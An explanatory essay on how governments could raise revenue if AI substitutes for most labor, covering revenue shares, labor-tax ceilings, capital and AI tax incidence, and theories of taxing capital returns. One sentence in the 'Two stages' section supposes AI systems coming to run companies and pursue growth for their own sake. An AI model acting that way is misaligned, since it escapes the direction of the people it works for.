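# Optimal tax design when AI substitutes for most labor

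## What happens to tax revenue when wages shrink

Optimal tax theory studies how a government should raise money and redistribute income with the least harm to the economy. Its standard advice is based on economies where most income is pay for work. If machines did nearly all the work, income would go mainly to their owners, and wages would shrink, along with the revenue from any tax tied to them. Economists have begun to work out what governments could tax instead. The urgency of that question depends on how much of today's revenue comes from taxing wages.

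### Where the money comes from now

The US federal government collected $5,235 billion in fiscal 2025. Of that, $2,656 billion came from individual income taxes, $1,748 billion from payroll taxes and $452 billion from corporate income taxes, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). Receipts reached a record $5.40 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

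Compared with the United States, most other rich countries rely less on income tax and more on value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that firms pay at each stage of production. The OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) reports that taxes averaged 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024 across the organization's 38 member countries, most of them rich. The table compares the OECD's 2023 breakdown of tax revenue with the American federal shares from the Joint Economic Committee's *April 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026).

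| Share of tax revenue | US federal government, fiscal 2025 | OECD average, all levels of government, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 50.7% | 23.7% |
| Payroll taxes and social security contributions | 33.4% | 25.5% |
| Corporate income tax | 8.6% | 11.9% |
| Taxes on consumption and imports | 3.7% (customs duties only) | 31.3% |
| Property taxes | none | 5.1% |
| Everything else | 3.5% | 2.5% |

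A tax base is what a tax falls on, such as wages for a payroll tax or shop sales for a sales tax. Personal income tax falls on both wages and other income, so the table understates how much revenue depends on work. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, attributed about three quarters of US federal revenue to labor. In their 2023 data, payroll taxes supplied 36 percent of revenue and individual income tax 49 percent, and only about a fifth of the income tax came from business and investment income. They count retirement income as labor income, which is reasonable because most pensions are deferred pay. The same calculation with fiscal 2025 shares gives 74 percent.

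Elsewhere the direct dependence is smaller. Across 29 countries with estimates collected by the OECD (2025), tax on employees' earnings averaged 6.0 percent of GDP, out of 8.6 percent for the whole personal income tax, while tax on individuals' capital income averaged 0.5 percent. If that split holds for the other OECD members, wages directly supply about 42 percent of all OECD tax revenue. Consumption taxes supply another 31 percent, and households pay most of those out of wages too. Consumption taxes depend less on wages, however, because a VAT collects just as much on a purchase made with capital income.

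### The problem a tax system has to solve

Governments tax earnings because they can observe people's incomes but not their abilities. Bastani and Waldenström (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, trace the modern theory to work by the economist James Mirrlees in 1971. In this theory, a government wants to raise revenue and move income from people who can earn a lot to people who can't, while losing as little output as possible. Someone earning $50,000 may be a gifted lawyer working two days a week or a cleaner with two jobs. If tax officials could tell them apart, they could charge each a fixed tax based on ability, and nobody could reduce it by working less. A tax on earnings, however, leads some people to earn less.

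The resulting loss of output depends partly on the wedge, the gap a tax opens between what a buyer pays and what a seller keeps. London Loves Business reported in *Taxes on labour continue to rise across OECD countries* (2026) that the wedge for a one-earner couple with two children on the average wage averaged 26.2 percent across the OECD in 2025. Of every $100 the employer spends on that worker, the government ends up with $26.20 after paying family benefits. The loss also depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in a quantity when its after-tax price changes by one percent. If the elasticity of labor supply is 0.5, a 10 percent cut in take-home pay reduces hours worked by about 5 percent.

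The simplest spending tool is the lump-sum transfer, a payment that does not depend on what the recipient earns or does, such as $500 a month to every adult. A flat tax combined with an equal payment to everyone is progressive overall, because the payment exceeds the tax for poor households but not for rich ones.

Income from capital can be divided into a normal return and economic rent. The normal return is the risk-adjusted return just high enough to make an investment worthwhile. If investors will build a warehouse for 6 percent a year but not for 5, the normal return is 6 percent. Economic rent is anything above that. If the warehouse earns 10 percent because it has the only permit near the port, 4 points are rent, and taxing them would not have stopped anyone from building it. Taxing the other 6 might have, which is why the optimal tax on the normal return is zero in many standard models.

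Optimal tax theory developed around the problem that governments cannot observe people's talent. If people come to differ mainly in what they own, that problem matters less, and the limits on taxation have to come from something else.

### The ceiling on labor taxes

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a working paper of the Brookings Institution and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Korinek and Lockwood (2026) derive an upper limit on the revenue that wage taxes can raise as wages shrink. Both are economists at the University of Virginia, and Korinek also holds an unpaid seat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI company with an interest in how governments tax AI. Brookings says that Anthropic had no input into the analysis and no right to review it.

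Their model starts from a standard production function, the Cobb-Douglas form, in which output Y depends on capital K, labor L and the level of technology A:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

In competitive markets, capital owners receive a fraction α of output Y, called the capital share, and workers receive the rest, 1−α, called the labor share. If output is $100 and wages are $60, the labor share is 60 percent. A tax on wages at rate τ therefore raises τ(1−α)Y.

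The tax also makes Y smaller. Labor supply varies with take-home pay, in proportion to (1−τ)^ε, where ε is the labor-supply elasticity. Labor enters the production function with the exponent 1−α, so if the capital stock stays put, output varies in proportion to (1−τ)^(ε(1−α)). Multiply the two effects together and revenue is proportional to

τ × (1−τ)^(ε(1−α))

which rises with the tax rate, peaks, and falls to nothing at 100 percent. This hump is the Laffer curve. Setting its slope to zero puts the peak at a tax rate of 1/(1+ε(1−α)). Multiplying that rate by the labor share gives the most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of output:

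maximum revenue / output = (1−α) / (1+ε(1−α))

If ε = 0.5 and the capital share is 0.4, close to today's, the tax rate on wages that raises the most revenue is 77 percent, and it raises 46 percent of output. At a capital share of 0.9, that rate is 95 percent, but it raises only 9.5 percent of output, less than a third of the share that the average OECD government collects now.

The 46 percent figure overstates how much labor taxes can raise, because it is a share of output that the tax has already reduced. At a 77 percent rate, people in the model work about half as much as they would untaxed, and output drops by more than a third. Measured against untaxed output, the two ceilings are closer to 30 percent and 8 percent.

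The elasticity ε, which economists have debated for decades, matters little once labor's share of output is small. At a capital share of 0.4, the ceiling on wage tax revenue is 60 percent of output if ε is zero and 37.5 percent if ε is one. At a capital share of 0.9, the ceilings are 10 percent and 9.1 percent. This conclusion doesn't depend heavily on the Cobb-Douglas form, since no tax on wages can collect more than total wages. The model cannot be used to predict whether the capital share will rise, because in a Cobb-Douglas economy that share, α, stays constant as machines accumulate. Korinek and Lockwood raise α by assumption and work out the consequences.

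The formula also gives a rough estimate of the minimum labor share needed to raise a given amount of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood put total US taxes, at all levels of government, at around 25 percent of GDP. With ε = 0.5, labor taxes alone could not raise that much at any tax rate once the labor share fell below about 29 percent.

No government sets labor taxes near the revenue peak, so a rougher calculation gives a better idea than the ceiling of what would happen if the tax code stayed the same. In the OECD figures, taxes on wages raise about 14.6 percent of GDP, and corporate and personal taxes on capital income raise about 4.5 percent. If the labor share fell from 60 percent to 10 percent and revenue from each tax changed in proportion to its base, wage taxes would raise 2.4 percent of GDP and capital taxes about 10 percent. Their total would fall from roughly 19 percent of GDP to 12.5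 percent, which would be a serious loss, though well short of a collapse. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the extra capital income shows up as taxable profit. Korinek and Lockwood point out that AI companies that reinvest most of their surplus might report very little profit.

The figures so far are shares of output, and revenue can rise in dollars while falling as a share of output. The revenue ceiling drops from 46 percent of output to 9.5 percent, so the maximum revenue in dollars holds steady if output grows about fivefold. For example, 46 percent of a $30 trillion economy, about the size of America's, is $13.8 trillion, and 9.5 percent of a $150 trillion economy is $14.3 trillion. Output would grow that much in about 17 years at 10 percent a year, or 53 years at 3 percent. If the tax rate stays the same, output has to grow sixfold to keep revenue steady,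 because it takes that much growth to keep total wages where they were.

Whether constant dollar revenue would be enough depends on what the money is for. A fixed debt gets easier to carry as the economy grows, but redistribution doesn't if people judge their position against their neighbors'. Korinek and Lockwood note that the usual measures of social welfare put weight on relative inequality, so a fall in revenue as a share of the economy would push governments toward other taxes even in a boom.

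### Has the labor share started to fall?

For tax revenue, AI counts as substituting for most labor when labor's share of income falls far below its present level. This could happen through mass unemployment, or nearly everyone could keep a job while wages fall because software does the same work for less. The limiting case is what Korinek and Lockwood call transformative AI, meaning machines, including robots, that can perform essentially all economically valuable work.

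Published figures show nothing on that scale. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (June 2026), Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes new taxes on AI, examined official US data. By his reading, the labor share of net income rose until the early 2000s, dipped modestly, and has since returned close to its long-run average of 69 percent. Bastani and Waldenström found that net labor shares were broadly stable in most OECD countries from 1995 to 2021, with a decline in the United States and apparent increases in France, Italy and the United Kingdom.

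Korinek and Lockwood write that labor's share of income has already declined in recent decades. Much of the disagreement about this decline is over how to treat depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Suppose an economy produces $100, pays $60 in wages and spends $15 on replacing old machines. Labor's gross share is 60 percent, but its share of the $85 left after replacement is 71 percent. If wages fall to $58 and replacement costs rise to $18, the gross share falls two points while the net share stays at 71 percent. Bastani and Waldenström say this is why research using gross figures shows a steeper decline. The net measure is arguably the better guide for tax purposes, since money spent replacing old servers is not income that anyone can spend.

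More recently, American Action Forum's *Debt and Deficit (Lack of) Progress Report* (2026) found that over the first ten months of fiscal 2026, US payroll tax receipts rose 3 percent and individual income tax receipts rose 7 percent, while corporate tax receipts fell 24 percent. Payroll tax is the clearest signal of wages among the three, because capital gains raise income tax receipts when the stock market does well. Its 3 percent rise is modest, but it isn't erosion. The fall in corporate tax is odd, since receipts ought to grow as income moves toward capital. Part of the reason is presumably the 2025 tax law, which lets firms deduct the full cost of equipment and research immediately.

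Evidence on displacement is thinner. In January 2026, Korinek and Lockwood wrote that AI might be contributing to recent weak job data, but that this was not yet clear. Bastani and Waldenström summarize an older study of online job postings in the United States during the 2010s. Firms whose work suited AI hired fewer people for non-AI jobs, but the study detected no effect on employment or wages across the economy. The software it covers was far weaker than today's, so it provides little evidence about what comes next.

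The case that human work keeps its value rests mostly on history. Michel argues that new machines have always eliminated some jobs but have also created industries and made the remaining workers more productive, which raised wages. Michel cites a review in which a 1 percent increase in capital per worker raises wages by about 3 percent. That is surprisingly high, since the Cobb-Douglas model above implies a rise of 0.4 percent, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on the estimate. A broader and stronger point is that workers can get richer while their share of income falls, provided the economy grows fast enough.

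History is a weaker guide if the machines can also do the new jobs. Past inventions raised wages because people had to run, repair and sell them, but transformative AI would by definition do those things too. The remaining work would be what customers want a person to do. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge in a footnote that demand for certain human-produced goods and services may last even alongside extremely capable machines. If such work kept the labor share at 30 percent, the ceiling on labor taxes (again with ε = 0.5) would be about 26 percent of output, roughly the total that American governments collect today. At a 10 percent share, the ceiling would be the 9.5 percent already worked out.

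### Two stages

Once wages are a small part of income, what a government can tax depends on who uses the output. Korinek and Lockwood divide the transition into two stages on that basis. In stage 1, machines produce most of the output, but people still consume most of it, either as owners of capital or as recipients of transfers. Labor taxes raise less, and consumption taxes become the main source of revenue, supplemented by taxes on the normal return to capital. In stage 2, AI systems themselves use a growing share of output, in data centers, power plants and further AI, and little of that share reaches human consumers. This could happen because a few owners who already have more than they can spend reinvest nearly all their returns, or because AI systems come to run companies and pursue growth for its own sake. A consumption tax then misses much of the economy, and the government has to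 tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood think the first stage may already be beginning and treat the second as a hypothetical, useful mainly for testing whether a tax system would still work under those conditions.

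## Who ends up paying a tax on capital or AI

Companies that own AI capital would be legally responsible for paying a tax on it, but they may respond by raising prices, cutting pay or paying smaller dividends. Economists therefore distinguish legal incidence, which is who has to hand over the money, from economic incidence, which is who becomes poorer. Employers hand over their share of payroll tax, for example, but the Cato Institute notes that workers bear most of its cost through lower wages. Only people can bear the economic burden of a tax. In *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, Hebous and Klemm (2026) make this one of their arguments against taxes aimed specifically at AI.

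The burden falls on whoever can least easily change what they do. In a competitive market, the share of a small tax that buyers pay through higher prices is

buyers' share = ε_S / (ε_S + ε_D)

where ε_S is the elasticity of supply and ε_D the elasticity of demand, ignoring its minus sign. If sellers respond to price three times as strongly as buyers do, buyers bear three quarters of the tax. Land is an extreme case. Nobody can move a plot or make less of it, so its owner bears all of a tax on its value.

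### How a tax on capital can lower wages

The textbook case is a small open economy, a country too small to affect the return that investors can get elsewhere. Investors put capital there until its return after tax matches the world return, r. With the Cobb-Douglas production function from the previous section and a tax at rate t on the return, that condition is

(1−t) × α × A × (K/L)^(α−1) = r

When t goes up, capital per worker (K/L) has to fall until the remaining machines earn enough to cover the tax. It falls in proportion to (1−t)^(1/(1−α)). Workers with fewer machines produce less, and their wage changes in proportion to

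(1−t)^(α/(1−α))

With a capital share of one third, the exponent is 0.5, so a 20 percent tax lowers wages by about 11 percent (0.8 to the power 0.5 is 0.894). The tax also reduces capital by 28 percent.

If output was $100 before the tax, wages fall by about $7 and the government collects about $6. Investors lose nothing, because the capital that left earns the same return abroad. Workers would have been better off paying the $6 directly through a tax on wages, if they kept working the same hours.

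The economist Arnold Harberger showed in 1962 that capital owners, rather than workers, bear the whole corporate tax in a closed economy, where capital cannot move abroad. The United States is somewhere between a closed economy and one where capital moves freely across borders, and the Congressional Budget Office assumes that capital owners bear 75 percent of the corporate tax and workers 25 percent.

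### What workers have borne so far

Some of the best evidence comes from Germany, where about 10,000 municipalities each set their own business tax rate on a base that the federal government defines. Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch used this variation to compare towns that raised the rate with towns that didn't, and concluded that workers bore 51 percent of the burden, according to their summary in LSE Business Review (2018).

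*Capitalists, Workers and Landlords* (Gstrein, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) studies the same tax using more than 17,000 rate changes and millions of property listings from 2008 to 2019. It finds that a one-point increase lowered wages by about 1 percent, profits by 2 percent, commercial property prices by 2 percent and home prices by 1 percent. It estimates that firm owners bore 58 percent of the burden, commercial landowners 20 percent, residential landowners 12 percent and workers 11 percent. The wage effect is close to the one in the earlier study, so most of the gap between the two estimates of workers' share, 51 and 11 percent, must come from how each study converts wage changes into shares of the burden. Including landowners explains part of the gap. Firm owners bore nearly all of the tax in its first year, and the burden then moved gradually to the other groups.

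*Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers' Earnings* (Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues, 2026) estimates who gained from the 2017 US tax cut by comparing C and S corporations of similar size in the same industry. The law lowered the top rate on C corporations, which pay corporate tax, from 35 to 21 percent. It gave a smaller cut to S corporations, whose owners pay tax on the profits through their personal returns. Firm owners received 60 percent of the gains, executives 8 percent, and other workers in the top tenth of earners 32 percent. The study found no measurable gain for the other 90 percent of workers. These are short-run results, and the sample leaves out publicly traded companies, so it provides little direct evidence about the largest technology firms.

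Economic rent makes up 60 percent or more of the US corporate tax base, according to Brookings' *Rethinking the incidence of the corporate income tax*. Shareholders are usually thought to bear a tax on economic rent, but firms share some of that rent with managers and executives, which would explain why the best-paid employees gained from the 2017 corporate tax cut.

The evidence that ordinary workers bear a large share of corporate taxes has weakened. The Cato Institute puts their share at more than half and likely three quarters, and Salmon (2025), in a review for the Mercatus Center, argues that labor may bear a substantial share in open economies. However, Knaisch and Pöschel (2024), in *Wage response to corporate income taxes*, pooled the published estimates and found signs that studies with unexpected results were less likely to be published. After correcting for this, they found no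 significant average link between corporate taxes and wages, although the effect was larger in emerging countries. Margolin's *Micro vs. Macro Corporate Tax Incidence* used French tax returns to show that wage effects measured by comparing firms can differ greatly from the effect on the whole economy. A later version concluded that workers bear a relatively small share of the total burden.

Workers in rich countries seem to bear 10 to 40 percent of the tax, with well-paid workers bearing most of that share. Tax increases may work differently from cuts, though. In a survey experiment with German firms, *The Asymmetric Incidence of Business Taxes* (2025) found that cuts were more likely to benefit workers and investment, while firms tended to pass increases on.

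### When AI can do the same work as a person

In the open-economy model, machines make workers more productive, so losing machines lowers pay. The effect changes if AI can replace the worker. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses the production function

Y = K^α × (H + φa)^(1−α)

where H is human work, a is AI capital, φ is the amount of human work that one unit of AI capital replaces, and K is everything else that production needs, such as buildings. Human and AI work simply add together, so no employer will pay a person more than the AI costs for the same work. If AI does an hour's bookkeeping for $8, a bookkeeper who is no better at it earns at most $8 an hour. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, get the same result. In their model, the wage of workers whom AI can replace equals the price of AI, and it falls as AI gets more productive.

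A tax on AI use raises that ceiling. Suppose output is $100, of which AI capital earns $60, people earn $6.70 and the owners of buildings earn $33.30. The buildings can't move, and AI capital has to earn the world return. A 20 percent tax on AI's earnings raises the cost of AI by 25 percent, which raises wages by the same percentage, to $8.30. More than half of the AI capital leaves, but this doesn't lower wages. The government collects about $6.90. Output falls to $64, and much less work is done in the buildings. Their owners bear the tax, losing $12, which is more than workers and the government gain together.

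The wage gain depends on the buildings staying in place. If investors could move everything, they would stop replacing buildings that earned less than the world return, and firms would need less human and AI work. AI capital would keep leaving until none remained. Wages would then return to their starting level, the tax would raise no revenue, and the economy would be much smaller. In real economies only some capital can move, so a tax on AI can raise wages for a while, and possibly permanently where land or permits are the scarce input. Proposals to tax robots to support routine workers' wages rely on the same effect.

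Other workers can lose from the tax. In Jackson and Kanik's model, workers such as doctors and teachers, whom AI helps but cannot replace, earn a fixed share of total output. If a tax on AI reduces output, their pay drops, and the engineers who build AI also earn less because there is less of it to build.

The result also depends on what is taxed. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that a proportional tax on profits does not change a firm's decision to automate, because the choice that maximizes its profit also maximizes the 80 percent left after a 20 percent tax. Such a tax does not raise wages, and the owners bear it. A charge on each unit of automation does change the decision. The argument applies to profit after deducting the full cost of capital. Most corporate taxes also fall partly on the normal return to capital, and that part can discourage investment.

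Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect labor to keep a substantial share of income if people remain essential to some tasks, because human work becomes the scarce input and pays well. Workers would then lose when capital leaves, as in the open-economy result, and the loss grows with the capital share. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, a 20 percent tax lowers wages by 28 percent when the capital share is 0.6 and by 87 percent when it is 0.9. Those figures assume that capital moves freely until it earns exactly the world return, which overstates how much capital relocates in practice.

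### Who pays when there are almost no wages

If there are no wages to cut, a capital tax has to fall on owners or customers. If one small country taxes capital and investors can go elsewhere, the tax falls on whatever can't leave, such as land with a good power connection, and on customers who have to buy locally. A clinic run by robots can raise its prices to cover the tax because its patients live nearby, but a chip factory that sells at world prices can't.

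If every country charged the same tax, owners could not avoid it by moving their capital, and they would bear the tax unless they saved less in response. Growiec and colleagues expect computing hardware and robots to earn nearly all income once AI can do all essential work. Their owners would be a small group if ownership stayed as it is. The paper cites a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for US public stock ownership, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. Some of the burden would still fall on ordinary savers. Kennedy and colleagues use figures in which the bottom 90 percent of earners own about a fifth of C corporations, and Bastani and Waldenström point out that workers' pension funds could be major owners of successful AI firms.

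Whether foreign owners bear the tax matters most to countries that import their AI. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, income from foreign-owned capital and AI goes abroad unless the government taxes it first. Kennedy and colleagues estimate that foreigners received 20 percent of the gains from the 2017 US tax cut for C corporations, so they would presumably bear a similar share if Congress reversed it. A country can shift a tax onto foreigners only if they earn more there than they could elsewhere. Otherwise they can raise their prices or stop selling, and local customers bear the burden.

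### How much of a tax on AI services reaches customers

AI companies charge developers by the token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Suppose it costs a company $1.00 to process a million tokens and the government adds a tax of 20 cents. In a highly competitive market, the price is close to cost, so it rises from $1.00 to $1.20 and customers pay the whole tax. If chips are in short supply and companies can't easily add or withdraw capacity, the supply elasticity ε_S is low and chip owners bear more of the tax.

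A monopolist might pass on less or more than the full tax. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist raises its price by 10 cents in response to a 20-cent tax. If demand has a constant elasticity of 2, the price that maximizes profit is twice the cost, so the same tax raises the price by 40 cents. Market power therefore doesn't guarantee that shareholders will pay a tax on AI use. Shareholders would pay a tax on monopoly profit, because it doesn't change the price that maximizes profit.

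Recent prices suggest that competition is getting stronger. Fortune (2026) reported in September that effective prices had fallen 38 percent at OpenAI and 22 percent at Anthropic since August 1. Anthropic still charged nearly twice as much as OpenAI, but its advantage was shrinking. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* found that the cost of capability matching GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, fell about 90 percent in 16 months. It interprets this as a sign that companies are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. If so, they might absorb a new tax for a time. With prices falling this fast, customers might notice a modest tax only as a smaller price cut.

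Competition also limits how much a tax on AI companies' profits can raise. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that the owners of AI models keep 25 percent of the value added in cognitive work. Without that markup, competition eliminates the surplus, and a robot tax or corporate tax captures very little of the value AI creates. Jackson and Kanik find that even a monopolist's profits are at first too small to compensate the workers AI displaces, but later become large enough.

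### Current owners and new investment

A tax can fall on people who never pay it themselves, by lowering the price of what they own. Suppose a company with a lasting monopoly earns $100 million a year and investors want a 5 percent return. The company is worth $2 billion. If the government announces a permanent 20 percent tax on its profit, the company will keep $80 million a year and its value will drop to $1.6 billion. Whoever holds the shares that day loses $400 million. Someone who buys the company a week later pays $1.6 billion, earns the usual 5 percent and bears none of the tax, even though the company pays it every year. Economists call this capitalization. It explains why German landowners bear part of a tax that their tenants pay. Gstrein and colleagues found that land prices fell along with property prices, which suggests that the drop was not mainly due to people building less.

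New investment is different because investors can still decide against it. If a data center costs $2 billion to build and would earn $100 million a year, the same tax lowers its return from 5 percent to 4, and investors won't build it until they expect to earn $125 million a year. With fewer data centers built, computing gets more expensive and the owners of existing ones recover some of their loss. The burden of a tax on assets that people can build more of therefore shifts over time from owners to users. With land or a secure monopoly, the loss stays with whoever owned it when the tax was announced.

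Much of the effect of the 2017 US corporate tax cut was on existing owners. Furno (2021), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms*, found that it led to large payouts to shareholders and a modest boost to the economy, while the tax cuts of the 1960s raised investment and output with little effect on payouts.

Korinek and Lockwood model a one-time tax on the capital people already hold separately from a tax on its future returns. Owners can't undo investments they have already made, so the one-time tax doesn't discourage those investments. This holds only if the tax comes as a surprise and investors believe the government won't repeat it. If they expect another one, they will treat it as a tax on their next investments.

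## Taxing the ordinary return on capital

A one-time tax works only if it is a surprise, and governments need revenue every year. The obvious annual tax is on capital income. Part of that income is the normal return, the minimum investors need to make an investment worthwhile. For decades, the standard advice in public finance was not to tax this return. That advice rests on a few theorems. When wages disappear, some of their premises fail and others become more realistic.

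### The case for zero

People save to buy things later, so a tax on the return to saving is a tax on later purchases, and it rises the longer the saver waits. Suppose someone saves $1,000 at 5 percent for 40 years. Untaxed, it grows to $7,040. If the government takes 30 percent of the return each year, the money grows at 3.5 percent and reaches $3,959, which buys 44 percent less. A 78 percent sales tax in year 40 would have the same effect. For purchases made after only one year of saving, the equivalent sales tax is 1.4 percent.

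Higher returns make this much worse. At a 20 percent return, a figure that Korinek and Lockwood use to illustrate an economy run by AI, the $1,000 grows to $1.47 million untaxed and $189,000 taxed. The same 30 percent tax rate reduces what the savings could buy by 87 percent.

Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that a government that can tax earnings shouldn't tax some goods more than others if how much people work doesn't affect how they divide a given budget among goods. Under that assumption, the government can't learn anything about people's earning power from their purchases that it can't learn from their salaries. A special tax on yachts takes money from high earners, but an income tax can take the same money from the same people without discouraging them from buying yachts. The same reasoning applies to a tax on savings, which makes dinner at age 70 more expensive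 relative to dinner at 30.

Kenneth Judd in 1985 and Christophe Chamley in 1986 used a different argument to conclude that the tax on capital should be zero in the long run. Both studied proportional taxes set by a government that can commit to its future policy forever. In Judd's economy, capitalists own and save everything, workers never save, and the government taxes capitalists to help workers. In Chamley's economy everyone is alike, and the government taxes capital so that it can tax wages less. Savers in both models plan over an infinite future and keep holding capital only if its return after tax makes up for their impatience. If they need 4 percent after tax, a 50 percent tax shrinks the capital stock until capital earns 8 percent before tax. Workers then have fewer machines and lower pay, as in the open economy of the previous section, although here the missing capital was never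 built rather than moved abroad. Judd concluded that even a government that cares only about workers should eventually stop taxing capital.

Korinek and Lockwood prove a version that describes a specific reform. Starting from any constant set of taxes that includes one on the normal return, the government abolishes that tax, raises the consumption tax to replace the revenue, and cuts the wage tax until an hour's work buys what it bought before. For example, a worker who pays a 30 percent wage tax can buy 70 cents' worth of goods per dollar earned, and still can if a new 10 percent consumption tax is matched by a cut in the wage tax to 23 percent. The after-tax return on saving rises, and in the model some households gain and none lose.

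Capital owners still pay under this reform, because a higher consumption tax reduces what their existing wealth can buy. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that an unexpected increase is an implicit levy on that wealth. But owners can't reduce the tax they owe by saving less, as they could under a tax on the return to capital. The result also holds in their economy without labor, where output is proportional to capital (Y = AK, with A the output from each unit of capital).

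### Testing the premises

The long-run theorems were weaker than economists had believed for three decades. Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, proved that in Judd's own model the long-run tax is positive and significant whenever the intertemporal elasticity of substitution is below one. That elasticity measures how strongly people postpone spending when saving pays better. If it is low, capitalists who expect heavy taxes later will feel poorer and save more now. The government gains from that extra saving, so its best policy is to delay heavy taxes and then actually impose them. Judd had assumed that the economy settles into a steady state, but some quantities in the model need not settle, as Iovino (2015) pointed out in a discussion of an early draft.

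With an elasticity of exactly one, capitalists save a fixed fraction of their wealth each year whatever the tax. If that fraction is 96 percent and the government gives no weight to capitalists' own welfare, the best long-run policy permanently taxes away about half the return on capital, which earns about 8.5 percent before tax and 4.2 percent after it. With an elasticity above one, the optimal tax eventually falls to zero, but Straub and Werning found that it can stay high for centuries first. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, traces Judd's zero-tax result to an unstated assumption about how saving responds to taxes. Korinek and Lockwood themselves describe an elasticity below one as the most empirically relevant case.

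Chamley's result is only slightly more robust. His model has an upper limit on the capital tax, and under some conditions the best policy keeps the tax at that limit permanently. Straub and Werning also reject the argument that capital taxes must be wrong because they amount to an ever-rising consumption tax, like the 78 percent in the example above.

None of this overturns Korinek and Lockwood's reform, because Chamley and Judd restricted the use of consumption taxes, which the reform doesn't. But Korinek and Lockwood's proof assumes that people are equally willing to shift spending over time, that their relative earning power stays constant through life, and that nobody is short of credit. For example, a 25-year-old who expects a good salary at 40 but can't borrow against it has nothing to save, so she gets no benefit from tax-free saving while paying the higher consumption tax immediately.

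Limits on borrowing are one reason why optimal capital taxes are high in some models of today's economy. Bastani and Waldenström describe one in which workers face unpredictable wages and the optimal tax on capital income is 48 percent, or 60 percent if capital raises the productivity of skilled workers more than that of others. These rates depend on wage risk and on pay gaps between workers, so they are of little use for an economy without labor. An argument that capital taxes discourage able people from working less and living on their savings is also of little use there.

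The assumption that people live forever describes households poorly in 2026, but it might become more accurate. Its defenders take it to mean that parents care about their heirs as much as about themselves, though real parents seem to care less. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites research finding that around half of what people leave behind is money left over because they died sooner than they had planned for. Trammell and Patel favor taxing large inheritances in particular, because this would reduce saving by less than taxing the living would. They also expect a growing share of income to go to trusts and foundations that commit to spending slowly, which the assumption might describe fairly well by 2060. If AI lengthens lives, individual owners will also have longer to plan for.

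The Atkinson-Stiglitz result also assumes that people save alike. If two people earn the same salary but one inherited a fortune or gets better returns, only a tax that reaches capital can redistribute between them. Bastani and Waldenström report simulations in which most people should face higher tax rates on capital income than on wages if larger fortunes earn higher returns. This result disappears if high returns go to people who also have high earning ability. Trammell and Patel think large fortunes do have an advantage, because the fastest-growing companies are increasingly closed to small investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now.

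The premise that fails most completely without labor is that wealth consists of saved wages. If all wealth were saved wages, the income tax would already have reached it. After full automation, wealth would date from before the transition, or come from inheritance or from the returns on either, and a wage tax could not reach it. Korinek and Lockwood's case for a zero rate doesn't need this premise either, but only because their consumption tax reaches old wealth when the owner spends it. Their case therefore depends on how far a government can raise the consumption tax.

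### When the consumption tax reaches its limit

In the economy without labor, Korinek and Lockwood's ideal consumption tax has no upper limit. Raising it brings everyone's consumption closer to equal, and it never discourages saving because the rate is the same at every date. Real consumption taxes do have a limit, because at very high rates people buy on the black market or make things at home, and collection gets harder. If ownership is still unequal when the tax reaches that limit, the optimal tax on the normal return is above zero.

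A small tax on capital income does little harm compared with what it redistributes. Take two households, one with $900,000 of capital and the other with $100,000, both earning 10 percent. A 1 percent tax on their capital income raises $1,000, and returning it in equal shares moves $400 from the richer household to the poorer one. If the elasticity of capital is one, the lost income is about $5 by the usual approximation. A 10 percent tax moves $4,000 and loses about $500. The transfer grows tenfold and the loss a hundredfold, so a government should limit the tax but still set it above zero.

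Korinek and Lockwood don't say what the tax rate on the ordinary return should be. In their formula, the rate rises as capital ownership becomes more concentrated, falls as future consumption becomes more sensitive to the tax, and is zero if everyone owns the same amount of capital. It also rises if officials can't distinguish the ordinary return from the return on scarce assets such as land, which is a problem for taxes on excess profits too.

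### How high should the rate be?

Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez argued in 2011 that governments should tax capital income without exempting the normal return, partly because a zero rate on capital income would encourage business owners to report their pay as dividends instead of wages. This problem becomes smaller as AI reduces wages, because there is less pay to relabel.

Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva supplied a formula for the rate in 2018:

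τ = (1−g) / (1−g+e)

Here g is the social value of an extra dollar for capital owners, compared with a dollar divided equally among everyone. A g of 0.2 means society values the owners' dollar at 20 cents. The elasticity e is the percentage change in the capital stock when the share of the return that owners keep rises by one percent.

The formula balances the gain and the loss from a slightly higher rate. Suppose capital earns $100, g is 0.2, e is 0.5 and the tax rate is 61.5 percent. Before capital responds, raising the rate by one percentage point brings in $1. Society values the dollar owners lose at 20 cents, so the net gain is 80 cents. But owners now keep 37.5 percent of the return instead of 38.5, a drop of 2.6 percent, so the capital stock falls by 1.3 percent and the government loses about 80 cents of existing revenue. The gain and loss cancel, so 61.5 percent is the optimal rate.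 If e is 2, the optimal rate is 29 percent. If owners' welfare counts for nothing, the optimal rates are 67 percent when e is 0.5 and 33 percent when e is 2.

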